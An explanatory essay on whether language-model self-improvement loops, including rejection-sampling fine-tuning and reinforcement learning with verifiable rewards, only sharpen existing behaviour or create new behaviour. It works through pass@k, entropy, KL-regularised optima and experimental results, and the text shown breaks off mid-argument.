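# Whether self-improvement loops sharpen a model's existing behaviour or create new behaviour

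## Self-improvement loops and what would count as new behaviour

In a self-improvement loop, a language model produces text, some process keeps or scores part of that text, and the model trains on the result. The cycle usually repeats. Interest in such loops has grown quickly. Of the 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 74% appeared in 2026, though their search methods favoured recent work, so the true growth is probably less steep. The usual motive, according to Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, is that expert-written training data is expensive and human feedback carries less information once a model performs about as well as the people giving it.

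One view is that a model that learns from its own output can only come to do more often what it already did sometimes, and another is that it can learn to do new things it could not do before. The words "already" and "new" are unclear here until they are defined in terms of probability.

### A language model as a probability distribution

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling program draws a token at random in line with these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

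π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁ … y_H₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the response. So any particular long response is improbable. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each multiply out to about 0.00004. For this reason, researchers who want to know what a model can do usually add up the probability of all responses that reach the same final answer, or of all responses that pass a check.

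The many outputs with low probability form the *tail* of the distribution. *Entropy* measures how spread out the distribution is: H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outputs. It is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. A model's entropy can rise over one kind of output and fall over another. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average entropy over next tokens rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while its entropy over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

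*Temperature* is a setting of the sampling program. At temperature T, the program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and favours the likely tokens. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes squaring token by token from squaring the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and that X leads to ten equally likely endings while Y leads to only one. Squaring the first-token probabilities and rescaling raises X to 0.69. But each response that begins with X has probability 0.06, against 0.4 for the single response that begins with Y, so squaring whole responses and rescaling raises Y to 0.82.

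Finally, the *base model* is the model as it was before the loop began, so what counts as new depends on the training it had already had. Many experiments start well after pre-training (learning to predict general text), although the term often suggests a model fresh from that stage. For example, the base model in the comparison by Wu and colleagues had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of a larger system.

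### Generate, select, train

Almost every self-improvement loop has three steps. The model generates outputs, a selection step filters or scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights. Yang and colleagues use a similar division, and add that "self" does not rule out outside help. A loop may use unit tests, an answer key or a separate scoring model, so long as it runs without people correcting each round. Whatever does the judging is the *verifier*. In a *closed loop*, in the strict sense, every answer, label and reward comes from the model in training. (Some surveys use the phrase for any loop without human review.)

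*Self-distillation* involves the least selection. The model generates answers, or full probability distributions over tokens, and then trains to imitate them with little or no filtering.

In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the model writes many answers to each prompt, a check filters out the failures, and the model trains on the rest as if a person had written them. The check doesn't have to use the right answer. In one procedure that Huang and colleagues analyse, the model writes N responses per prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the one with the highest score.

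*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses failures as well as successes. In a common version, the model attempts one problem several times, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward across the attempts. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

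*Self-play* extends the generating step by having the model also write the problems or play the opponent. The loop then selects on the outcome. In the extreme case, the loop uses no outside problems.

### One prompt, four answers

These choices can have quite different effects. Suppose a model gives one of four answers to a prompt. Answer A is wrong and has probability 0.60. Answers B, C and D are all correct (for example, three working programs for the same job) and have probabilities 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The model is right 40% of the time, and D is in the tail of its distribution.

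| | A (wrong) | B | C | D | Correct in total | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.93 |
| Squared and rescaled | 0.786 | 0.196 | 0.018 | 0.0002 | 0.214 | 0.58 |
| Correct answers only | 0 | 0.750 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.64 |

In a loop with no selection, the model generates many answers, and training matches it to their frequencies. Each answer's expected share of the sample equals its old probability, so on average the probabilities don't change. Any systematic change has to come from selection or from how the network learns.

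Suppose we draw answers in pairs and keep an answer only when both members of the pair agree. The chance that both are A is 0.60², and the same holds for the other answers, so the kept answers follow the squared and rescaled distribution. The wrong answer, A, rises from 0.60 to 0.786, and the correct total falls from 0.40 to 0.214. A further round brings A to 0.941. This is *likelihood sharpening*, a shift toward the answers to which the model already gives the highest probability, using no information about correctness. If A had been correct, the same rule would have raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.786. Huang and colleagues found that, for one small model on competition mathematics, correct responses tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones, so the rule can help on such problems.

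The last row of the table shows what happens when a verifier rejects A and the model trains only on correct answers. This is *reward reweighting*. It multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 2.5, so B, C and D keep their old proportions of 30 to 9 to 1. Wu and colleagues prove the general version for a pass-or-fail reward. The distribution that reaches a given success rate while staying closest to the base model multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and in the limit it is the base model restricted to correct responses. The verifier supplies the information that A is wrong, which can't be inferred from the four probabilities.

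Reward reweighting doesn't always lower entropy, either. If training multiplies the weight of the correct answers by nine instead of removing A, their total probability reaches 0.857 and entropy rises slightly, from 0.93 to 0.96. A fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence about which kind of change occurred.

*Sharpening* without an adjective covers both kinds. It means any change that concentrates probability on outputs the base model could already produce within a feasible number of samples. Huang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a shift toward outputs that the model itself scores highly.

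Real loops can also lose rare answers by chance, because they use finite samples. If the model answers the prompt 50 times, the probability that D never appears is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. (D's average share across samples is still 1%, because any sample that includes D has a share of at least one in 50, or 2%.) A verifier can't prevent this loss, since it can approve D only if D appears. If training then reproduced the sample exactly, D would be gone, and no later round could bring it back. Over many generations, such losses contribute to *model collapse*, in which rare content disappears first and quality declines later.

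The example treats a model as a table with one row per prompt, but a real network shares its weights across prompts, so training on some prompts can make an answer more likely on another where it never appeared. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works, but another becomes the better choice after repeated failures. In one reinforcement learning run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine pairings of obstacle and tool, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. This happened because the run had reinforced a general habit of switching after failure on the other puzzles.

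### Counting successes with pass@k

Most of the evidence in the debate uses a measure called *pass@k*: the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a given problem is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over problems. In the four-answer example, the base model has a pass@1 of 0.40 and a pass@10 of 0.994. After likelihood sharpening, pass@1 falls to 0.214 but pass@10 is still 0.91. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring what it can reach at all.

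In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate c/n into the first formula, but this is biased: the curve bends downward in p, so sampling noise pulls the average estimate below the truth. With 2 correct answers in 10 and k = 5, the estimator gives 0.78 and the shortcut 0.67.

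Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. One of the problems shown in the paper had a single-sample success rate of 0.005, which still gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The best sampling temperature for one mid-sized model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied samples help more when k is large. Comparing two models at large k therefore partly compares how varied their samples are.

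Pass@k also becomes less informative at large k, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ approaches 1 for any p above zero. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 possible values, on which an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 tries. Random guessing among 30 values would succeed at least once in 100 tries 97% of the time. The paper proposes Cover@τ instead, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Suppose one model succeeds half the time on every problem, and another always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10, the first model's pass@k rises to 0.999 while the second's stays at 0.5. Cover@τ at τ = 0.8 reverses the ranking, with 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

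Wu and colleagues also show that exact reward reweighting, applied to each question separately, never lowers expected pass@k at any k, because it never lowers the chance that a single sample is correct. So when a trained model falls behind its base model at large k, as several teams have reported, something beyond pure reweighting has happened. Possible causes include loss through finite sampling and interference between problems.

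### Four senses of "new"

In the strictest sense, an output is new only if the base model gave it probability zero. Almost no outputs meet this definition, because a softmax over finite scores gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a positive probability. The exceptions come mostly from the sampling program, which can be set to discard the least likely tokens. Even an untrained network with random weights gives every correct proof some tiny probability, so by this definition pre-training creates nothing new either. All training "only moves probability around", so saying this of a self-improvement loop doesn't show whether the loop creates new behaviour.

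A more useful definition of new behaviour is an output that the model could not previously reach within a feasible number of samples. *Effective support* is the set of outputs, or of solved problems, that turn up within a stated number of samples. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) adds the word "effective" because finite sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. According to Wu and colleagues, a problem with no successes in 8,192 samples could still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

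Support in this sense depends on the budget, in training as much as in testing. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch tools when the switch made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the training text. At the 1-in-232 level, with four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt made the switch and won predicted whether a run would succeed, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. An observer who saw only the short runs could have concluded that reinforcement learning cannot find this behaviour, although it did in longer runs with the same base models and method.

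The sampling budget also blurs the border between sharpening and new behaviour. In the four-answer example, pure reward reweighting raises the probability of D from 0.01 to 0.025, and its chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples from 40% to 72%. D goes from usually absent to usually present, though its share among the correct answers stays the same. Whether that counts as new depends on the budget, so a claim that a model "could not" do something means little without a stated number of samples.

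New behaviour can also be a new combination of existing steps. A model may reliably carry out each step of a solution when someone sets the steps up one at a time, yet almost never combine them unaided until training makes the full solution common. Qu builds a framework on this idea by measuring how often the base model produces complete solutions and how well it performs the *primitive skills*, meaning the individual steps on their own. Where both are high, training amplifies existing behaviour. Where the skills are present but complete solutions are rare, the difficulty is composition. Where the skills are missing, Qu expects reinforcement on final answers to work poorly and suggests teaching the skills by other means first. The steps are hard to identify, however, because a model may solve a problem by a route that nobody listed, or fail a test of a skill only because the test presents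 it oddly.

Last, a result may be new to the world, such as a theorem nobody had proved or an algorithm nobody had written. According to the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that use a language model to search for programs, have discovered algorithms. This kind of novelty is independent of the other senses. A strong base model might easily produce a result unknown to everyone if someone prompted it to, while a textbook proof can be far outside the effective support of a small model.

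### The positions in the debate

Most of the published argument concerns RLVR, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts it into two camps. One holds that RLVR elicits reasoning the base model already contained. The other, which the paper supports, holds that RLVR induces complex reasoning paths that were absent before, by improving the simpler steps that make them up. Several recent papers say the answer depends on the conditions of training. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) allows that RLVR can in principle discover solutions missing from the training data, but notes that in practice it reinforces only what the model happens to sample. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that RLVR can teach behaviours the base model almost never produces, if the reward is correct and gives feedback often enough. According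 to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the outcome depends on the training that came before, and Qu holds that the question can be answered only in relation to the state of the base model.

The disagreement is about whether loops make solutions available that no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have found, and whether they can do so by combining steps the model had only carried out separately. Almost nobody in this dispute needs "new" to mean that the base model gave the behaviour zero probability, and few of the experiments aim at results new to the world.

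## The case that loops only sharpen

The case starts from a limit in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let T stand for the right answers to some set of questions, M for the base model, and M′ for a model trained only on M's outputs. Then

I(T; M′) ≤ I(T; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Whatever anyone does with M's outputs, the new model can't hold more information about the right answers than M already did. Huang and colleagues begin with this limit and ask why training without outside feedback should help at all.

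Their explanation is that the base model contains "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely brings out and training can make easy to reach. They call this a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so naming them adds no information, but finding them can take more computing power than anyone has. The inequality applies to information, not to the computation needed to use it, so it is compatible with large gains in performance.

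Strictly, the inequality covers only closed loops. An answer key or a unit test gives the trained model a second source of information about T. Each pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit, and about 0.08 bits on average for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. That is a small amount, but it isn't zero, so the sharpening view needs another premise to cover RLVR. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) supplies one: reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. The model generates all of these attempts itself.

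### Easy to score, hard to find

Knowledge can stay hidden because scoring a response is often easier than producing a good one. Huang and colleagues study this gap with a very simple score, which they call a self-reward:

r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

The best response under this score is the one the base model gives the highest probability. Scoring a response takes little compute, since a program only has to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Finding the best response by checking all of them is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens.

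Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, doesn't reliably find the most likely response. In the earlier example with first tokens X and Y, it picks X, but the most likely response begins with Y. Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in general, which means that an efficient method for all cases would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses max-cut, the task of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. They construct a simple model whose early tokens assign each point to a group at random. A later token is more likely to take a certain value when the split cuts more links, so the most likely sequence encodes the best split. Finding that sequence is hard even though sampling from the model and scoring any one sequence are both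 easy. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that ordinary prompts are this hard.

If a response has a probability above one half, greedy decoding will return it, because every token in it must also have a conditional probability above one half. So a loop only has to raise the best response's probability above one half for greedy decoding to return it.

None of this makes the most likely response correct. Huang and colleagues treat that as an empirical question. In at least three of the four model-task pairings they plotted, correct responses clearly tended to have higher probability.

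### Two training procedures and their optimum

SFT-Sharpening, the procedure mentioned earlier, samples N responses from the model for each prompt and trains the model on the one its self-reward scores highest. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on example responses.) The aim is for a single response from the trained model to be as good as the one previously selected from N.

RLHF-Sharpening borrows the machinery of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the self-reward in place of human ratings. It looks for the model π that maximises

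E_π[r(y | x)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward. The second penalises moving away from the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is the average of log(π/π_base) over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution for each prompt. Define

π\*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(y | x)/β) / Z

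where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_base) = β log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π\*. The optimal model is therefore the base model with each response's probability reweighted by exp(r/β).

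When the reward is the log-probability, the formula reduces to π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. Setting β to 1 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which gives the likelihood-sharpening row in the four-answer table. A smaller β gives a higher power, and as β approaches zero, only the most likely response is left.

### What the optimum implies for rare answers

What this formula does to a rare response depends on the reward.

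Training on the log-probability reward makes rare answers even less likely relative to common ones. At β = 1, a response that starts out a hundredth as likely as the top one becomes a ten-thousandth as likely. No choice of β can make a response more likely than one that started out more common, even if the rarer response is better.

With a correctness reward of 1 or 0, by contrast, the probability of each correct response grows by a factor of exp(1/β) relative to the wrong ones. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly one time in a million. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the optimal policy is right 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.05 it is right 99.8% of the time. So the algebra allows a very rare answer to become the most common one.

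Sampling limits what a loop can learn. The optimum assumes that the reward of every response is available, but a real loop has rewards only for the attempts the model makes. If the model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of including a success. Until one does, the question contributes nothing to training. The sharpening view of RLVR therefore depends on the claim that a loop can't find rare successes more efficiently.

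### Coverage, and an exception

Huang and colleagues make the cost of search precise with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E_x[1 / π_base(y\*(x) | x)]

Here y\*(x) is the most likely response to prompt x, and the average is over prompts. A low coefficient means good coverage. If the most likely response has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is 501, and the harder half contributes 500 of that.

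They prove that in the worst case, any method that learns about the base model only by sampling responses and scoring them needs a number of samples on the order of

C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

up to a logarithmic factor. Π is the set of models that training could produce, and ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail to push the likeliest response above one half. SFT-Sharpening matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how close to certainty the trained model must come. That makes it minimax optimal, meaning that no other method of this kind has a substantially better worst case. Halving ε costs four times as many samples. (A variant that stops sampling early on prompts where it has already found a high-probability response brings this down to twice as many.)

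The guarantee also assumes that the network can represent the sharpened distribution, which isn't always true. Huang and colleagues construct a two-token model whose architecture treats two of the possible first tokens identically. Neither token can have a probability above one half, so training can't fully sharpen the model.

Online exploration is the exception. RLHF-Sharpening can use an algorithm called XPO, which trains in rounds, samples from the updated model each time, and adds a bonus for exploration. If the set of possible models has enough structure, the scores of sampled responses also provide information about unsampled ones. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then depends on how hard the set of models is to explore, instead of on C_cov. In one family, where d known features determine each response's probability, this number grows only polynomially with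 d, even in examples where C_cov grows exponentially.

The result requires the base model's most likely response to be clearly more probable than the runner-up. The paper describes its d-feature example as stylised, since anyone who could read the base model's parameters could sharpen it by rescaling them. The experiments test only SFT-Sharpening. The theorem still matters for the wider debate because it bears on what counts as new behaviour. The paper classes the procedure as sharpening because it aims only at the base model's most likely response. But even that response may be so improbable that no feasible number of samples would include it, and judged by effective support, making it the usual response creates new behaviour.

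### How much likelihood sharpening gained

In their experiments without training, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most likely one. This was more accurate than taking a single ordinary sample in every pairing of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, a harder baseline, accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 pairings and fell in 18. Mistral-7B gained 26.1% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, while GPT-3.5 lost 11.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These are relative changes, which can look large when the starting accuracy is low.

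Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to two causes. Some base models were too weak on a task for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases the rule favoured short responses, which tend to score higher because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together, but which leave less room to work through a problem. Selecting by the most common answer, or by log-probability per token, generally gave larger gains.

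The researchers then trained on the selected responses, in four pairings that they chose because selection had looked particularly promising there.

| Model | Task | Relative gain over the base model's greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% (± 2.4) |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (true-or-false logic) | 12.5% (± 1.1) |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% (± 5.6) |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% (± 0.6) |

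Each figure averages three runs and uses the best checkpoint from each, which inflates the results. The Mistral runs lost accuracy at first and spent about 90% of their training steps recovering. The experiments show that a closed loop can improve a model with no outside judgement of correctness, but they provide little evidence of how often it will.

### Habits from pre-training

A different kind of evidence for the sharpening view of RLVR is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pre-training put in. This is hard to check on public models, because few developers publish their pre-training data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pre-trained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text included up to three sets of worked maths problems in recognisably different formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two styles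 of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. The team then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K and tracked which format the models wrote in.

A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code by the end of its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during that shift. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples improved by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly toward the end. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable at a similar pass@1, so the narrowing wasn't necessary for the gain in accuracy.

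The winning format was not always the most common or the most accurate. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the starting proportions were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but the model ended up using OpenMathInstruct1 and finished with lower accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets switched to prose, initially its least common format.

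These results support the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies existing patterns, but they don't fit the formula for π\* very well. Exact reward reweighting preserves the proportions among correct answers, so it wouldn't eliminate all the formats but one. One format probably takes over because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a success in that format on one prompt makes it more likely on all of them.

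Gandhi and colleagues studied reasoning habits instead. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Both models played poorly at first. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed four useful behaviours more often than Llama did: checking its results, abandoning approaches that weren't working, setting subgoals, and reasoning backward from the target.

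To test whether these habits made the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. It did equally well when every solution in the fine-tuning set reached a wrong answer, so the improvement didn't depend on seeing correct solutions. Extra length didn't explain it either, because fine-tuning on meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%. Continued pre-training on web mathematics, filtered to contain more of the four behaviours, also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

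This is probably the best evidence that the starting model limits what a loop can achieve. In these experiments, the habits came from outside text rather than from the loop. But each run was short and used only four attempts per prompt. A larger budget can change such a result, as it did in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. Gandhi and colleagues show that Llama's habits were too rare for a loop of 250 steps to build on, but they don't rule out that a longer loop could.

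### Gains from random rewards

If a loop only brings out what a model already has, it may not need an accurate reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that models such as Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, could improve substantially with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the answer. The second rewards only wrong answers. The third rewards the model for matching a wrong answer that won a majority vote among its own samples.

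Random rewards fall on good and bad answers alike, so on average they don't push the model in any direction. Any steady improvement must come from the training algorithm or something in the model. One possible cause is clipping, a rule in many RLVR algorithms that stops updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, say 20%, in one update. An upward push on a token at 0.9 can never reach that limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but a downward push reaches it at 0.72. Clipping therefore cancels some downward pushes on likely tokens but no upward ones, so random rewards can sharpen a model toward what it already tends to write.

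*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also gives an algorithmic explanation, describing clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* instead points to contamination, meaning that test problems were already in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* develops that explanation by examining the network's internals, and describes a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its method treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, but the model's answers could also change for other reasons, including chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This helps rule out contaminated training problems, but the test problems need a separate check.

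Qwen models may also have unusually useful habits. Gandhi and colleagues found all four of the reasoning behaviours they studied more often in Qwen-2.5-3B than in Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size. Almost any training that makes such a model more consistent might raise its scores.

The base model already had both the memorised answers and the useful habits, so either explanation is compatible with sharpening. Both explanations also limit how far the finding extends. It shows that some gains on some Qwen models need no information from the reward, which is a reason to distrust results that rest on those models alone. Correct rewards may still do more than random ones.

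### Where the theory and real training differ

The formula for π\* describes one prompt at a time and a base model that stays fixed. Neither is true of a real loop.

A moving base makes little difference on its own. Suppose each round solves the problem exactly and its result becomes the base for the next. With the same correctness reward throughout, T rounds at penalty β give the same distribution as one round at β/T, so four rounds at 0.2 are equivalent to one at 0.05. If the reward is the current model's own log-probability, the effect compounds faster. At β = 1, the original base probabilities are squared after one round, raised to the fourth power after two, and raised to the eighth after three. In both cases, the original formula already describes the final distribution.

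Generalisation across prompts is a more serious problem for the argument. Training on easy questions can change the answers to hard ones, so a loop may not have to find a rare success by brute force. For the question that the base model gets right one time in a million, suppose practice on easier questions multiplies the odds of success by 30 in each round. After three rounds the success rate is about 2.6%, and 50 attempts have a 74% chance of including a correct answer, which the verifier can then reward. The loop can therefore learn from a question once the current model sometimes answers it correctly, even if the original base model almost never did.

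Although the factor of 30 is invented, Zhao and colleagues did observe transfer. They trained their 1-billion-parameter models only on GSM8K questions, then tested them on the harder MATH-500 set. Pass@1 rose for all five pre-training mixtures, by 4 to 10.4 percentage points. Pass@64 had fallen on GSM8K, but it improved on problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, where pass@1 barely changed. A defender of the sharpening view could note that the largest MATH gains, around 10 points, went to models that had seen similar problems in pre-training. But a mixture with MATH-style problems solved in code gained 4 points, while one with only TinyGSM's grade-school problems gained 4.8. Familiar material explains why transfer was possible, but it doesn't make the coverage bound apply. That bound is for methods that try to recover the original model's most likely responses by sampling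 from it, and reinforcement learning on a correctness reward isn't one of them.

The argument that loops only sharpen is strongest for closed loops that reward likelihood and explore only through ordinary sampling. For RLVR, it depends on how far generalisation usually takes a model beyond its existing behaviour, which has to be measured.

### What to expect if the view is right

If loops only sharpen, a base model with enough attempts should solve nearly every problem that the trained model solves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known attempt to check this with pass@k. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model should also recover most of the trained model's accuracy without any training.

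On this view, a closed loop that uses likelihood can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of prompts on which the base model's most likely response is correct. That share can in principle be estimated in advance. Further rounds bring accuracy closer to it, but make a wrong answer more likely on the remaining prompts.

If loops only sharpen existing behaviour, the same loop should help one base model and stall on another. When a model lacks a needed habit, a little outside text that supplies it should help more than extra rounds of the loop. Inaccurate rewards should help only where the base model already leans toward the right answer, so the gains from random rewards should disappear when models that lack the relevant habits are given uncontaminated tests.

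The strongest evidence against the view that loops only sharpen existing behaviour would be a problem that the base model never solves within a large, stated number of samples but the trained model solves regularly. The problem would have to be absent from all earlier training data, and the loop's only outside input would have to be a verdict on each attempt.

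## The case that loops can create new behaviour

Those who think loops can create new behaviour argue that even a verdict of right or wrong on each attempt gives the model information from outside itself, and that modest gains on single steps can let it produce whole solutions for the first time. They can also point to systems that have already improved well beyond their starting abilities.

### What a pass-or-fail check adds

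The data-processing inequality limits only closed loops, and an outside verifier adds information with each verdict. How much it adds depends on how predictable the verdict was. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the entropy formula again, in base 2 so that the result is in bits. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. For groups of eight attempts, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates about 0.81 bits per attempt when two succeed and about 0.54 when one does. At p = 0.001, the average is only about 0.011 bits.

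That average combines successes and failures, which provide very different amounts of information. At p = 0.001, a success provides log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, while a failure provides about 0.0014 bits. Most of the information is therefore in the successes, and the model needs a thousand attempts on average to get one, compared with two at p = 0.5. In the common form of RLVR, the model also learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups meet that condition at p = 0.5, but only 0.8% do at p = 0.001.

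Long answers slow learning further. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that pre-training gets a training signal from every token, while reinforcement learning often gets a single number at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on the longest tasks, a pass-or-fail reward provides less than one bit of information per million generated tokens.

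Some researchers think this accounting is too pessimistic, and jeffhernandez1995 (2025) collects several of their replies. Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. Susan Zhang notes that the limit applies only when the whole attempt gets a single verdict, and that rewards for intermediate steps would provide more information as attempts get longer.

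Even so, a hundred thousand verdicts contain at most 12.5 kilobytes of information. In line with this, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that reinforcement learning works as well when it trains a small add-on to the network as when it trains all the weights. So little information doesn't rule out a new ability, because the figure leaves out the computation that a loop adds. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, yet they determine the best move in every position.

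### More reliable steps, longer solutions

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The probability of a complete solution is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too low for any realistic amount of sampling to find one. If training raises the reliability of each step to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is one success in about 200 attempts. Making each step 1.8 times as reliable therefore makes a complete solution about six trillion times as likely.

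The loop can make this improvement by practising on shorter problems that use the same steps. It can't do so on the 50-step problem, where it would never produce a correct solution. When each step has a reliability of 0.5, the model solves a two-step problem 25% of the time and a five-step problem 3% of the time, so a verifier has successes to reward. Once each step's reliability reaches 0.9, the model solves the 50-step problem in about 0.5% of attempts, which gives it a 64% chance of at least one correct solution in 200 attempts.

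Each step here only became more likely, which is sharpening. The complete solution, however, entered the model's effective support for the first time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* builds its case on this difference. It treats the probability of solving a problem q as the product of the probabilities of its M steps:

P(q) ≈ P(s₁) × P(s₂) × … × P(s_M)

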